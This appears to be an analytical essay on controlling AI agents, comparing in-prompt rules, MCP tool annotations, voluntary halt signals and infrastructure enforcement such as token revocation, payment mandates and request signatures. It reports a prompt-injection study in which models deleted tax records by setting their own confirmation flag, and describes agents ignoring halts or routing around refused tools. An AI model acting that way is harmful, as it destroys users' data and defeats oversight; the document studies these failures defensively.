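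The buyer's 200-euro cap also fails as a safety control if the marketplace's agent reads it. The agent can pay for a bicycle without consulting the field, so the check is not always invoked. It can also replace 200 with 300, so the check is not tamper-proof.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, apply Anderson's conditions to rules written into a language model's prompt and conclude that such rules fail all three. The model may not follow the rule. The untrusted text that the rule should govern can override it, because both reach the model in the same input. And nobody can verify a neural network's behaviour in the way Anderson wanted. In their table, however, they give partial credit on the first condition for models trained by their developers to give some instructions priority or to separate instructions from data.

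In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could fill in their own safety field. They gave five inexpensive models a note-deletion tool that ran only if an argument called `confirm` was true. The user asked them to delete one old draft, but the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete tax records as well. In the runs where the planted text did not mention `confirm`, the models attempted the extra deletion 169 times and succeeded 127 times by setting the argument themselves. One of the five models never attempted it, and stronger models might resist more often. But the field offered no protection once a model had decided to go ahead, because the model supplied the confirmation.

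Moving the check out of the model and into ordinary code helps. The buyer's harness could compare every payment with her cap, and planted text could not make it skip the comparison. Li and colleagues warn that this is necessary but not sufficient, because a check covers only the actions that pass through it. In their tests of coding agents, a file write that one tool refused could succeed through another. And if the code runs on the marketplace's computers, a hostile marketplace can remove it. The prepaid card comes much closer to Anderson's standard, since the bank checks every charge to the card and the marketplace can't edit the balance.

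Anderson thought that every commercial system of his day failed this standard, yet his plan still included interim repairs to systems already in use. A system that fails the standard may be worth improving, but nobody should rely on it against a determined attacker.

### The dispute over hints in MCP

MCP's developers had much the same argument about tool annotations, as Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026) recount in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* on the Model Context Protocol blog. During review of the first proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but he wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable".

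Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title, and especially those that describe how the tool operates. The post plays down the risk from titles, on the grounds that the worst outcome is a bad display name. That may understate the risk, because a user who sees a tool called "Check the price" could unknowingly approve a purchase.

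As a compromise, the developers called every annotation a hint, required clients to distrust hints by default, and let each client decide how much weight to give a hint based on what it knows about the server. This mostly left Spahr-Summers's question for the people who write clients to answer.

By March 2026 there were five open proposals for new annotations or closely related features. To judge them, the post suggests asking, among other questions, whether each proposal is for a hint or a contract. If an annotation is valuable only when it is true, its proposer is asking for a contract, which belongs in a layer that can enforce it, such as authorization or the runtime. A hint should remain useful even if some servers get it wrong.

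This is a good test for safety fields, though the answer can depend as much on the task as on the field. A halt to a web search is a hint, because a server that ignores it only wastes a little computing. A halt to a bicycle purchase is closer to a contract, because the buyer loses up to 200 euros if the marketplace ignores it. The buyer's spending cap and recorded approval are contracts too. A read-only label that lets a client skip a confirmation dialog is also a contract, and the post concedes that such a label is useless from an untrusted server.

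In the Model Context Protocol post, the maintainers also concede the sceptics' main point, that annotations aren't enforcement. They advise anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data to use network controls or a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. The remaining disagreement is whether a field that guarantees nothing is still worth having.

### False assurance

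Some sceptics think such a field is worse than nothing, because people who rely on it may drop a safeguard that works. Bellovin made this error in his specification when he told computers not to defend themselves against packets marked 0. Likewise, the buyer might decide she doesn't need a prepaid card because a marketplace advertises a halt function.

The study by Yao and colleagues offers some evidence that people rely on safeguards that aren't there. Before an MCP tool deletes data or moves money, the host (the application the user works in) can show a confirmation dialog, or the server can send a question for the host to relay to the user. The server can't detect whether the host has already asked. According to its instructions, one server that controls the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

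Of the 41 open-source hosts and developer kits that the researchers examined, 32 had no approval step by default. On 39 of the 41, marking a tool as destructive did not change whether the user saw a prompt. The researchers estimate that 90 percent of destructive tools in MCP's official registry have no confirmation of their own (95 percent confidence interval, 82 to 95). That includes roughly 20 percent whose only safeguard is the annotation, though the 20 percent figure is very uncertain.

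None of this proves that a field caused anyone to remove a safeguard. Many of these developers may never have thought of adding a confirmation, and the makers of developer kits leave approval to application developers. The QGIS server's instructions also cite a general belief about clients and mention no particular field. A causal test would have to compare similar servers with and without the annotation, or the same servers before and after they adopted it. The study does show that some developers skip a check because they expect the other side to make it, and that this expectation is often wrong.

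The maintainers reply that a client does not have to trust a hint. The client can feed the hint into a policy engine, a program that applies fixed rules to each tool call, and compare it with other information. For example, a rule might block tools that reach the outside world once a session has read private data. If the marketplace labels its `place_order` tool read-only but the tool requires a card number, the client can spot the contradiction and ask the buyer to confirm anyway.

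MCP's defaults assume the worst about a tool, so a hint can only relax a check. To relax it safely, the client needs some independent reason to think the tool is harmless, such as knowing that its own company runs the server. Many hints also add no information. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) found the destructive hint on 65.8 percent of 98,291 tools, but most of those tools also claimed to be read-only, which made the hint meaningless.

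Cautious defaults could still help a lot when servers are honest. Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications and found that 60.7 percent of the pairs had no enforced human approval by default. They calculate that this share would fall to 5.4 percent if every application asked the user for approval unless a tool was labeled safe. Users would also have to answer many more approval dialogs, and might stop reading them. For tools that looked destructive but weren't, the share of pairs requiring a dialog would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent. The dialog is the control in this scheme, and the label only exempts tools from it. In the remaining 5.4 percent of pairs, the server labels a destructive tool as safe, and a dishonest server could avoid the dialog in the same way by changing a single value.

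## The case for voluntary signals

Supporters of voluntary signals usually concede that a hostile program can ignore them. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop*, proposes a set of messages that a server can send to ask an AI agent to stay out or to stop, but says they are not a security boundary, since a malicious program with a valid login can carry on as before. Supporters argue that many programs would cooperate if asked, and that a request has some advantages over a block. It tells willing agents what the server wants, lets them stop cleanly, exposes those that refuse, and gives a court or a contract something to refer to.

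### Telling agents what they cannot see

An agent often lacks the information it needs to behave well. Munirathinam describes agents that log in to servers with the credentials of the people they work for. The server can't distinguish the agent from the person, so it can't notify only the agent that the owner doesn't want automated visitors. The agent can't infer this from a working password either.

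Munirathinam's "Recuse Signal" puts a voluntary signal in the text that a server displays at login. In one experiment, five language models had to check how much disk space was left on a server. Without the signal, they completed the task in 98 of 100 trials. When the login text barred automated access, four of the five models withdrew in more than half of their trials. The check was harmless and the credentials worked, so the models had no other reason to withdraw.

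An agent can also judge a request using information the server doesn't have. When the instructions said that the server's owner had authorised the check, one model, GPT-4o, usually went ahead despite the notice. Munirathinam considers this arguably correct. A block would have stopped the authorised check too. However, a false claim of authorisation would presumably have worked just as well.

In their March post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers point out that a tool's risk depends on what other tools the agent has. A tool that searches email is fairly harmless alone. But if the same agent can also read web pages and send messages, an attacker can plant an instruction on a page to get the agent to send out private emails. When these tools come from different servers, no single server has enough information to detect the combination. The client can detect and block it, but only if honest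 servers label what their tools do.

### Stopping in a safe state

Suppose that to buy the bicycle, the marketplace's agent reserves it, charges the buyer 150 euros, records the order and then books the courier. If an operator kills the program between the charge and the record, the buyer has paid for a bicycle that nobody will send. An agent that receives a halt at the same moment can refund the money before it stops. The operator could also refund the buyer, but would first have to work out how far the agent had got.

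Munirathinam's halt message has rules for this situation. Adapted to the bicycle, and shortened, it would read:

```
RECUSE/0.2 halt; reason=operator-request; id=bike-7
```

Under Munirathinam's rules, a compliant agent MUST stop the current operation and MUST NOT treat the unfinished task as a reason to continue. It SHOULD take only the minimal step needed to leave the system in a safe state, then report what it did and why it stopped. The rules also make agents treat an unreadable signal as an instruction to stay out, whereas the rate-limit draft has clients ignore a malformed field.

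These rules allow fewer exceptions than MCP's. But the agent still decides what counts as the minimal step, and a marketplace that earns a commission could claim that completing the sale qualifies. The buyer would do better to agree on the safe states in advance. For example, a halt before the charge could cancel the order, and a halt after it could trigger a refund.

An orderly stop also takes time and requires a working agent. Munirathinam's list of reasons for a halt includes a suspected compromise, but an agent under an attacker's control is the least likely to stop in an orderly way. In that case, cutting the agent off by force is probably worth a broken order.

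### Making a violation visible

If the buyer changes her mind, a halt field lets her agent record when it asked the marketplace to stop. Each Recuse message carries an ID for this purpose, and Munirathinam argues that a log of who received a stop request, and when, has value even if the receiving agent ignored it. A bank statement showing a later charge would complete the buyer's evidence.

The marketplace can still claim that the halt came too late or never arrived. A signed receipt would remove most of that excuse. If the marketplace's agent signs a receipt for the halt at 14:02 and charges the card at 14:05, the receipt is evidence that the halt arrived before the charge. Aiyer and colleagues considered this kind of proof easy. MCP's halt notice allows no reply, so the agent can't answer it with a receipt.

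A defined signal also lets people compare products. Because the specification defines what it means to obey a halt, Munirathinam could find out which models ignore one. Buyers can use such results to choose an agent, and developers can use them to find bugs, without having to show that anyone acted in bad faith.

### Congestion control on the internet

The best precedent for voluntary signals is probably the way computers share the internet's capacity. A router queues packets waiting for a busy link and discards packets when the queue is full. TCP, the protocol behind much of the web, treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion. Although the router doesn't force it to slow down, the sender cuts its rate, typically by about half, and then speeds up gradually until it loses another packet.

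Engineers programmed computers to send data more slowly when the network was congested, after severe congestion on the early internet. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reports that in October 1986 the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. The remedy spread because it came with the operating system. Most users never knew that their computers were limiting how fast they sent data, and anyone who wanted to cheat had to change the networking code. A signal that few receivers honour by default can fare much worse, as did Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to track the user.

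Floyd and Fall (1999), in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, warned that this cooperation might not last. Some applications, such as streaming audio and video, could use UDP, a simpler protocol without congestion control. On a crowded link, TCP senders would slow down, and senders that didn't would take the capacity they gave up. Floyd and Fall also feared a more general failure, in which links fill with packets that a narrower link further along discards, so that the network is busy but delivers very little.

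They proposed that routers identify such flows and restrict them during congestion. One of their tests compares a flow's rate with the highest rate that a well-behaved TCP sender would reach under the same conditions:

$$T \le \frac{1.5\sqrt{2/3}\; B}{R\sqrt{p}}$$

Here *T* is the sending rate in bytes per second, *B* is the packet size in bytes, *R* is the round-trip time in seconds, and *p* is the fraction of packets lost. With 1,500-byte packets, a round trip of 0.1 seconds and a loss rate of 1 percent, the limit is about 184,000 bytes per second. If losses rise to 4 percent, the limit halves, and a sender that continues at the old rate exceeds it. The voluntary norm thus gave routers a standard for recognising violations. But Floyd and Fall did not expect goodwill to be enough, so they wanted routers to restrict violators to give developers a reason to include congestion control.

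The general collapse they feared has not happened. QUIC, a newer protocol that carries a good deal of web traffic, runs over UDP, but its own standard includes congestion control. Cooperation is still imperfect. Early versions of BBR, a congestion control method from Google, could take much more than an equal share of a link in some conditions, and a dishonest receiver can trick an honest sender into sending too fast. Some routers now keep flows in separate queues, so an aggressive sender mostly delays itself. The internet's record therefore supports voluntary signals backed by some enforcement.

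Agent developers could copy TCP's use of shared code. If MCP's main software kits stopped work by default when a halt arrived, many servers would comply even if their developers had never thought about halts. The analogy is weaker for purchases, because TCP can slow down regardless of what the data is for, but a software kit has no built-in way to refund a bicycle. The incentives also differ, since a marketplace that ignores a halt may keep a 15-euro commission, while a sender that doesn't slow down gets a somewhat faster download.

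Another difference is how much damage one violator can do. A single sender can't transmit faster than its own connection allows, and that connection is usually slow compared with the links in the middle of the network. An agent with access to a company's bank account has no such natural limit.

### How concentrated harm changes the value of a signal

The share of harm that a voluntary signal prevents depends on how much harm hostile agents do. Suppose that, of 1,000 agents that receive a signal, 900 obey it, 80 carelessly miss it, and 20 are hostile and ignore it. Without the signal, each non-hostile agent would do one unit of harm and each hostile agent would do *h* units. The signal prevents 900 of those 980 + 20*h* units.

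| Harm per hostile agent (*h*) | Total harm without the signal | Share the signal removes | Increase in hostile harm that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 90% | 4,500% |
| 50 | 1,980 | 45% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 20,980 | 4% | 4.5% |

Agents obey the signal at the same rate in the first and last rows, but it looks excellent in the first and nearly useless in the last. The share drops below half once a hostile agent does more than 41 times as much harm as an ordinary one. If developers fixed all 80 careless agents, the share would rise from 90 to 98 percent in the first row, but only from 4.3 to 4.7 percent in the last.

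However, the signal prevents 900 units of harm in every row. Someone deciding whether to add a halt field should compare those 900 units with what it takes to add the field. Preventing them can be worthwhile even if they are a small share of a very large total.

Sceptics worry that the signal gives false assurance, and the last column shows how much extra harm from relaxed safeguards would cancel its benefit. If hostile agents do little damage to begin with, their harm would have to grow 46-fold. If each does 1,000 units of damage, an increase of 4.5 percent is enough. Signals are therefore safest to rely on for tasks such as web searches and polite crawling, and riskiest where a few agents could do most of the damage.

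A voluntary signal removes a larger share of the total harm when a limit caps the worst case. Suppose a spending limit that no agent can exceed reduces *h* from 1,000 to 50 and leaves the other agents unaffected. Total harm falls from 20,980 to 1,980, and the signal then removes nearly half of what is left. In this example the signal is much less important than the limit, but it reduces harm that the limit doesn't prevent, because 980 agents each do a small amount of damage well below the limit.

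### Ignored robots.txt files in American and European law

Ignoring a signal may also have legal consequences for an endpoint. The best-tested example is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that automated visitors may fetch. Martijn Koster introduced the convention in 1994, and the IETF published it as RFC 9309 in 2022. The standard states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advises website owners to protect sensitive pages by other means.

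An American court took much the same view in Ziff Davis v. OpenAI. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and Mashable, accused OpenAI of scraping its websites even though their robots.txt files disallowed OpenAI's crawler. Among other claims, it alleged that OpenAI had violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Judge Stein dismissed that claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). Stein compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn, and held that disregarding a request is not circumvention.

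Ziff Davis then tried to amend its complaint to allege that reputable companies configure their crawlers to obey robots.txt automatically, that OpenAI had encouraged website owners to rely on the file, and that OpenAI had reconfigured its crawler to bypass it after employees found that obeying it hindered their work. Stein had to assume these allegations were true, but he refused the amendment because the file has no effect unless a crawler's developer chooses to honour it. Widespread obedience by default, which makes congestion control work so well, did not make robots.txt a barrier under the law.

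The ruling does not make scraping lawful. OpenAI had not asked the court to dismiss the main copyright infringement claims, which continue. Stein decided only that robots.txt does not control access, which is a separate question from whether it gives notice.

Ziff Davis had cited a 2007 case in which another court treated a robots.txt file as a technological measure. In that case, the file prevented people from viewing archived pages through the Wayback Machine. Stein found the case different for that reason, and the 2007 court had warned against generalising from its decision. The legal status of a signal may therefore depend on whether somebody has connected it to a system that enforces it.

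European law gives machine-readable requests more weight. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use. For online material, the directive cites machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate way to reserve it. A valid reservation removes the permission, so a company that copies the work anyway needs another legal basis. Research organisations have a separate exception for scientific research, which rightholders cannot override.

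The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and complying with copyright holders' reservations of rights. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models also commit to following robots.txt. In these cases, a signal can have a legal effect even if it doesn't stop a crawler. But these rules cover copyright, so they would not help a buyer whose halt signal a marketplace ignored.

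### Amazon's attempts to keep shopping agents out

Amazon v. Perplexity is closer to the bicycle purchase because it concerns a shopping agent. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can navigate Amazon's store for a customer. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it did not allow this. A program can identify itself to a website with a short text called a user-agent string. Perplexity declined to send one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

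Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The court initially gave Amazon's warnings considerable weight. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stay out of Amazon's systems, finding strong evidence that it had accessed them without authorisation after Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter. The judge wrote that the assistant had the customer's permission but not Amazon's.

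The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. It reasoned that the assistant is a tool and that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that, under this law, proving that Amazon had told Perplexity to stay away was not enough, because Amazon first had to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all. The decision therefore doesn't establish that a clear warning is worthless, since in the court's view the company Amazon had warned wasn't the one accessing its computers.

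The court kept its ruling narrow. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, it left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, such as under tort law, and a footnote preserved Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service for users. In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to bar the assistant.

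Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The notice invokes Amazon's contract with the customer, but Amazon relies on the block to enforce it. Amazon also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. In addition, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. A judge has since narrowed it but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

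Giving every notice legal force would have drawbacks. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, warns that people could accidentally incur serious liability if they had to research and confirm their permission to visit every service. He also expects website operators to claim more power than they need. But he asks why the law shouldn't support a preference that Amazon expressed so clearly.

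The bicycle buyer could avoid much of this uncertainty with a contract. If, under the marketplace's terms, a halt before payment canceled the order, her message would determine who bears the 150-euro loss, even if the agent ignored it. She would still need proof that the halt arrived in time. Because the courier's agreement is with the marketplace, her terms would also have to make the marketplace responsible for passing the halt on to the courier.

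## The case for enforcement by infrastructure, with or without a signal first

A good contract lets the buyer recover her 150 euros after the marketplace ignores her halt, but if her bank refuses the charge, she never loses the money. Supporters of enforcement by infrastructure want every important limit to work like the bank's refusal, at a point where the agent can't decline it. The Model Context Protocol maintainers advise client developers to keep their actual safety guarantees in deterministic controls, meaning ordinary code with fixed rules. AP2's *Agent Authorization*, part of the documentation for a payment protocol that Google created, similarly argues that even well-behaved agents need tighter constraints than people do, because they are less predictable.

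With an enforcement point, the buyer also doesn't need to work out why an agent misbehaves. A bank enforcing a 200-euro limit declines a 230-euro charge whether the agent misread the limit, ignored it to earn a commission, or belongs to a thief.

| Enforcement point | Who runs it | What it must see | Delay | Cost in privacy or dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token revocation | The server that accepts the token and the authorization server that issued it | The token on each call | A lookup per call, or none until the token needs renewal | With lookups, the issuer learns when and where the agent acts |
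| Ending the process | Whoever hosts the agent | Which process is doing which task | None | The buyer depends on the host |
| Cutting the network | Whoever runs the agent's network | Where the traffic comes from and goes | Almost none | The operator can watch the agent's connections |
| Metering | The server that receives the requests | Which client sent each request | Almost none | Clients can't stay anonymous |
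| Payment mandate | The buyer's bank or wallet | The payee, the amount and the buyer's limits | An extra exchange per purchase | Sellers must accept the wallet |
| Signature check | The website or a company that filters its traffic | Part of each request and the sender's public key | A key lookup on the first visit | The site can link all requests from one operator |

### From a halt to a loss of access

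Revocation takes away an agent's access, whereas a halt relies on the agent to stop using it. Revocation works only on an agent that needs a credential somebody else can cancel. If the buyer's agent malfunctions while ordering at the marketplace, the authorization server can revoke its token, and the marketplace's server will then reject its calls. Revoking that token won't stop a marketplace's agent that ignores the buyer's halt, because that agent doesn't need the token to complete the sale. The buyer must instead revoke the marketplace's permission to charge her card.

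A server must also be able to detect that a token is no longer valid. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes two ways to do this. Tokens can expire after about five minutes, so an agent has to keep renewing them, and the first renewal after revocation fails. Or the server can check with a service whether the token is still valid, which stops the agent sooner but delays the transaction. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, requires revocation to take effect immediately, both for finding tools and for calling them. A server that relies on expiry alone can't meet that requirement.

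Expiry times also match task lengths poorly. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out, a token can outlast its task or expire in the middle of it. The paper's remedies include limiting the number of uses and revoking the token on events such as the end of the task. It also warns that frequent approval requests tire users, who then grant broad standing permissions.

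Whoever hosts an agent can end its process without its agreement. This is more reliable than an agent framework's cancel function, because Khan found that a tool's action could still take effect after a framework had reported the run as cancelled. He built SoundGate, a separate program that must approve every action before it reaches the outside world. After an operator cancels a run, SoundGate blocks the run's remaining actions, including those from tool calls already under way. On a benchmark of retail customer-service tasks, it added about a millisecond to each write and blocked no legitimate writes.

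Khan's results assume that every action passes through the gate. He shows two ways to use the operating system's kernel to force network traffic through the gate, but an agent that can write to shared files or memory needs further restrictions. A harness can also enforce a halt by refusing to pass on its agent's tool calls.

Cutting the network connection requires less knowledge of the agent than any other method, but it also prevents the agent from issuing a refund.

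All these methods can leave work running elsewhere. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example that fits the bicycle well. An agent makes a reservation with a provider and queues a message to complete the order. The agent's operator then receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the token and sees the process exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so another program can still turn the reservation into a purchase. Shutting down that program would also be wrong if it handles other customers' orders.

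Zhu and Wang propose blocking the order where it would take effect. A central record first retires the buyer's authorization, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each provider then sets up a fence, a rule that rejects later actions based on the retired authorization. The provider also signs a statement of what it accepted before the fence and what it passed on. A coordinator compares these statements and can't declare the work stopped while a message between two providers is unaccounted for.

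In their small test suite, with no real providers, a scheduled action still went through when the operator only cancelled the task or only retired the authorization. Adding a fence blocked it. But if the courier offers no way to query or block its work, the result remains "indeterminate" however long the coordinator waits. A positive result doesn't undo a purchase that went through before the fence.

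Delegation makes revocation harder still. Some tokens let an agent create a copy with narrower permissions for another agent without contacting the issuer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes revocation in such systems as largely unsolved, because the issuer has no clear way to reach every copy. It recommends the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sharing security events between organisations in near real time. A revocation notice sent this way is still a signal, but it goes to the servers that control access, which usually have less reason than the agent to ignore it.

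### From a spending cap to a payment mandate

A server can count its clients' requests and reject those above a quota. But the marketplace gains when the buyer spends more, so someone on her side has to enforce her 200-euro budget. The bank that issued her prepaid card does this, and the card is in effect a token bound to a budget. But the bank doesn't know from the card what she wanted to buy, so the agent could spend the 200 euros on something else.

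Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds that information. It uses mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases made while the buyer is away. For the bicycle, the steps would be:

1. Her shopping agent drafts an "open" mandate with her limits, such as a maximum of 200 euros and a list of permitted sellers.
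2. A trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls, shows her the limits. After she approves them, it produces the signed mandate.
3. The agent finds a bicycle, and the marketplace signs a description of the order and its price.
4. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that order and sends it, along with the open one, to the buyer's credential provider, such as her bank or digital wallet.
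5. The credential provider checks the signatures and compares the order with her limits. If everything fits, it releases a payment credential for the purchase.
6. The marketplace checks a separate mandate for the goods, and its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this order.

If the bicycle costs 230 euros, the process stops at step 5. These checks must run in deterministic code, even if a company uses a language model for the rest of the transaction, so that the marketplace can't get an exception from the bank by sending a persuasive message.

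The 200-euro limit is a short entry in the open mandate, here with the amount in cents:

```json
{"type": "payment.amount_range", "max": 20000, "currency": "EUR"}
```

AP2 fails closed, because a checker must treat any limit it doesn't recognise in a mandate as violated. But both sides still have to read the number in the same way. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, yet its example uses 100.50. A wallet that read a maximum of 20000 cents as 20000 euros would allow a hundred times the intended amount.

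Checking on the buyer's side also hides her limit from the seller. The marketplace can see from the `maxSpend` field in the first bicycle message that she is willing to pay 200 euros, which is useful to anyone setting a price. In AP2, the limit is in the payment mandate, which goes to her credential provider and the payment processor. The marketplace receives only the mandate for the goods. This protection is weaker if the marketplace is its own payment processor, which AP2 allows.

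AP2 could also prevent the total from reaching 350 euros when the marketplace copies the 200-euro cap into its subcontract. If the order includes delivery, her wallet approves one payment for the whole order, and the marketplace has to pay the courier out of that payment.

Repeated use of a mandate is a bigger weakness. The maximum applies to each payment separately, so a 200-euro limit would also allow two bicycles at 150 euros each. AP2 forbids the shopping agent to reuse an open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. But that rule depends on compliance by the agent, which the mandate is supposed to constrain. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* allows wallets, card networks and payment processors to reject overlapping mandates but doesn't require it.

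AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests letting ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key. That would help if planted text had misled the language model, but not if an attacker controlled the whole shopping agent.

For subscriptions and other repeat purchases, AP2 has a separate budget limit. The checker must add up all earlier payments under the mandate and reject any new payment that would take the total above the maximum. This requires a shared record of past payments, which some software lacks. Farigate's product for checking AP2 mandates records budget limits as evidence but doesn't yet enforce them across payments, according to its documentation, *What your agent platform must present*. If the buyer can't be sure that her wallet keeps this total, a prepaid balance is the safer cap. She could use both, with the mandate controlling what the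 agent buys and the balance capping its total spending.

### From a claim of origin to a signature

Anyone can write "buyer-agent" in a name field, but only the holder of a secret key can produce a signature that matches it. Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group has been developing, applies this to automated visitors to websites. The company that runs an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other at a fixed address on its own website. Its agent then adds three lines to each request, shown here in simplified form:

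```
Signature-Agent: "https://buyer-agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
                 expires=1791360060;keyid="...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:...:
```

The first line gives the location of the public key. The second lists what the signature covers, including the address of the site the agent is visiting, and gives the signature's expiry time. The marketplace fetches the key, checks the signature in the third line and can reject the request if the check fails. A thief who copies these lines can use them only on the same site and only until the signature expires.

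The check has to happen where the encrypted connection ends. For many websites that is a content delivery network such as Cloudflare, which receives visitors' requests on the site's behalf. The signature identifies the company that runs the agent and need not reveal anything about the buyer. This protects her privacy, but the marketplace still can't tell whether she ordered anything.

AP2's mandates can supply that missing authority for purchases. Rosenberg and Jennings worried that an agent's language model might hallucinate a user's approval. AP2 requires the approval to come through the trusted surface, and a company that signs mandates for its users must keep its signing key inaccessible to the agent. A hallucinated approval would therefore lack a valid signature.

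*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending signatures to what agents claim they can do. In A2A, an agent writes its own card, and signing the card proves only who wrote it. Under InterSAGE, whoever distributes a skill or provides a tool signs a credential for it, and other agents check that credential before any work begins. An agent's identity card also has separate signatures for its developer, code, operator and the environment it runs in, so someone who takes over the operator's systems can't pass off different code as the original.

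Another party would then have to sign a marketplace's claim that its agent can handle halts. The signature would be only as reliable as the testing behind it, and a tested function can still go unused. InterSAGE is also an early design, and its paper leaves performance tests to later papers.

Web Bot Auth has a simpler gap, because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests. A marketplace that rejected all unsigned traffic would turn away its human customers, but if it accepts that traffic, an agent can omit the signature and pose as a browser. A signature check therefore does more to help agents that want to be recognized than to hinder agents that want to hide.

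### The centralization objection

Every enforcement point gives somebody the power to refuse service. If most marketplaces accept the same few wallets, and most websites rely on the same few networks to check signatures, the companies that run those wallets and networks could exclude a small agent developer, charge it for access or keep records of what its customers do.

Large companies are already prominent in this work. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing the payment specifications.

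AP2 offers two ways to establish that a user approved a mandate, with different risks of concentration. In the first, the bank trusts the company that provides the agent. This is simpler, but each new provider has to win the trust of every bank and marketplace separately, which favours companies they already know. In the second, the buyer holds a digital credential from an independent issuer and can use it to authorise agents from many providers. This makes it easier to switch agents, but the buyer depends on the issuer.

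Mark Nottingham responds to such worries in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023), published as RFC 9518. He defines centralization as a state in which one entity or a small group can exclusively observe, capture, control or extract rent from an internet function. He accepts that it can do serious harm, but argues that some functions need a central point. The domain name system, for example, has a single root, and enforcing common rules tends to create a choke point. Among other things, he advises standards designers to make it easy to switch providers and to limit the power a protocol gives to third parties.

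Web Bot Auth meets those criteria fairly well. Agent operators publish their own keys, so any website can check signatures itself or move to another network without requiring changes to the agents. Other enforcement points need no new central party, since a company can run SoundGate on its own machines and every server can meter its own clients. Payments are harder to decentralize, although a buyer already depends on a bank and a card network when she shops without an agent.

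Nottingham also concedes that standards bodies have limited ability to prevent centralization. An open format lets a small developer sign its requests, but doesn't oblige any website to accept them. The objection therefore seems strongest against lists of approved agents, especially if the company maintaining a list also sells its own agent.

### Sending the halt first, then revoking

An operator can combine enforcement with a halt signal by sending the halt, allowing a short grace period and then revoking the agent's credentials. A cooperative agent uses the grace period to release the bicycle it has reserved and report what it did. Revocation stops an agent that didn't understand the halt or chose to ignore it.

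The cost of this design is that calls can continue for some time after the halt. Their number has a simple upper limit:

$$N \le r\,(g + t)$$

Here *r* is the number of calls per second, *g* is the grace period in seconds, and *t* is the longest time in seconds that servers may still accept the token after revocation. Suppose the buyer's malfunctioning agent calls the marketplace twice a second, the grace period is 10 seconds, and tokens last 300 seconds. If the marketplace checks only the expiry time, the agent can renew its token just before revocation and keep using it for the full 300 seconds. The limit is 2 × (10 + 300) = 620 calls. If the marketplace instead checks every call against an up-to-date revocation list, *t* is zero and the agent can make at most 20 calls after the halt.

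| How the token works | Calls after the halt, at 2 per second | At 100 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts an hour | 7,220 | 361,000 |
| Lasts 300 seconds | 620 | 31,000 |
| Lasts 300 seconds, no renewal after the halt | 600 | 30,000 |
| Good for 50 calls | 70 | 1,050 |
| Server checks every call | 20 | 1,000 |

The first row is realistic. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) found that A2A doesn't enforce token expiry and that some tokens remain valid for hours. A sample mandate in AP2's documentation lasts an hour, although AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task.

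Refusing renewals as soon as the halt goes out saves only 20 calls at the slower rate, and it can stop a cooperative agent in the middle of a refund if its token expires.

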